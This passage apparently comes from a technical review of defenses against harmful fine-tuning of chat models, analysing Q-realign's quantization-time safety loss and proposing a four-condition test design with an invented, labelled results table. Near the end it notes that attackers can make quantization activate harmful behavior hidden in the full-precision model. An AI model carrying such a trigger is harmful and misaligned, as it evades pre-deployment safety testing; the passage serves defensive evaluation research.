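It starts from the chat model as it was before fine-tuning. At each layer, a simple linear classifier learns to separate the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones, which it does with over 90% accuracy. Harmful fine-tuning blurs this separation. Q-realign then quantizes the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, minimizing

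- ‖Wx − Ŵx̂‖² for harmless prompts, and
- λ log(1 + exp(−(u·x̂ + b))) for harmful prompts.

W and x are the layer's weights and inputs, Ŵ and x̂ are their quantized versions, and u and b come from the classifier. The first loss keeps ordinary behavior unchanged, and the second pushes harmful prompts back to the side of the boundary where they lay before fine-tuning. With λ = 1, the second loss is 3.05 for a prompt at −3 on the wrong side, 0.69 on the boundary and 0.05 at +3. The calibration set needs only 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, and the process takes about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card.

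Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with 5% harmful data, which raised its harmful score to 40.38%. Applying Q-realign at W8A8 lowered the score to 7.88%. Most of this drop almost certainly comes from Q-realign's safety loss rather than from rounding, since ordinary 8-bit quantization left harmfulness unchanged in experiments by Liu, Sun and colleagues.

Q-realign's own tests support this. For a model fine-tuned with 10% harmful data, reducing the share of harmful prompts in the calibration set from 75% to 50% raised the harmful score from 8.65% to 15.77%, at the same number of bits and nearly the same accuracy. When the set contained only harmful prompts, nothing in it preserved the model's ordinary behavior, and the model produced incoherent text that counted as harmless.

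Coarser rounding doesn't make the method safer either:

| Model fine-tuned with 10% harmful data | Harmful score | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no repair | 44.23% | 48.30% |
| Q-realign, W8A8 | 8.65% | 47.77% |
| Q-realign, W4A16 | 13.63% | 45.36% |
| Q-realign, W4A4 | 2.88% | 28.36% |

At W4A4, the model scores close to random guessing on the four-choice knowledge test. Tan and colleagues themselves call its low harmful score meaningless.

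Q-realign is therefore better understood as a brief round of safety training that adjusts a quantizer's settings. Its success doesn't mean that a standard 8-bit or 4-bit copy of a harmful model will be safer.

### Testing all four conditions

To learn whether a defense helps people who fine-tune a model and then compress it, a tester should measure four versions of the defended model: as released, compressed, fine-tuned, and fine-tuned then compressed. The tester should compare these with the same four versions of a model that had ordinary safety training, using the usual controls for general ability and incoherent replies. The harmful scores below are invented to illustrate possible results.

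| Version (invented scores) | Ordinary safety training | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2% | 2% |
| Compressed | 6% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned | 60% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned, then compressed | 61% | 45% |

Compression worsens the defended model's result by 30 points after fine-tuning, but by only three points without it. A paper that reported only the third row would therefore make the defense look excellent, and testing compression separately would not reveal the problem. This could happen if fine-tuning left most refusals intact but only slightly more likely than compliance, so that a small rounding error was enough to reverse them.

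This combined effect is the rise in score that compression causes after fine-tuning (the fourth score minus the third), minus the rise it causes without fine-tuning. For the defended model, it is (45 − 15) − (5 − 2) = 27 points. For the ordinary model, it is (61 − 60) − (6 − 2) = −3 points, perhaps because fine-tuning had already raised the score so high that compression could add little.

An attacker can also create such a gap on purpose. Kadadekar cites earlier work in which quantization activated harmful behavior that the full-precision model had suppressed, so a safety test run before compression would miss it.

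The fine-tuning step should include both ordinary and harmful data, because most people who customize a model don't want to remove its refusals. If testers expect people to use QLoRA, they should add a fifth version that is compressed first and fine-tuned afterwards. Testing this version would also show whether compression had erased a defense such as representation noising.

Existing results can't fill in the table, because each study uses its own models, attacks and judges. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about repair methods and offer a shared library for comparing them. The library also covers Vaccine and tamper-resistant training. They point out that safety is lost in the deployed model, not the released one, so the developer who fine-tuned it is usually best placed to measure the loss. For a compressed model, that means testing the exact quantized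 file that users will run.
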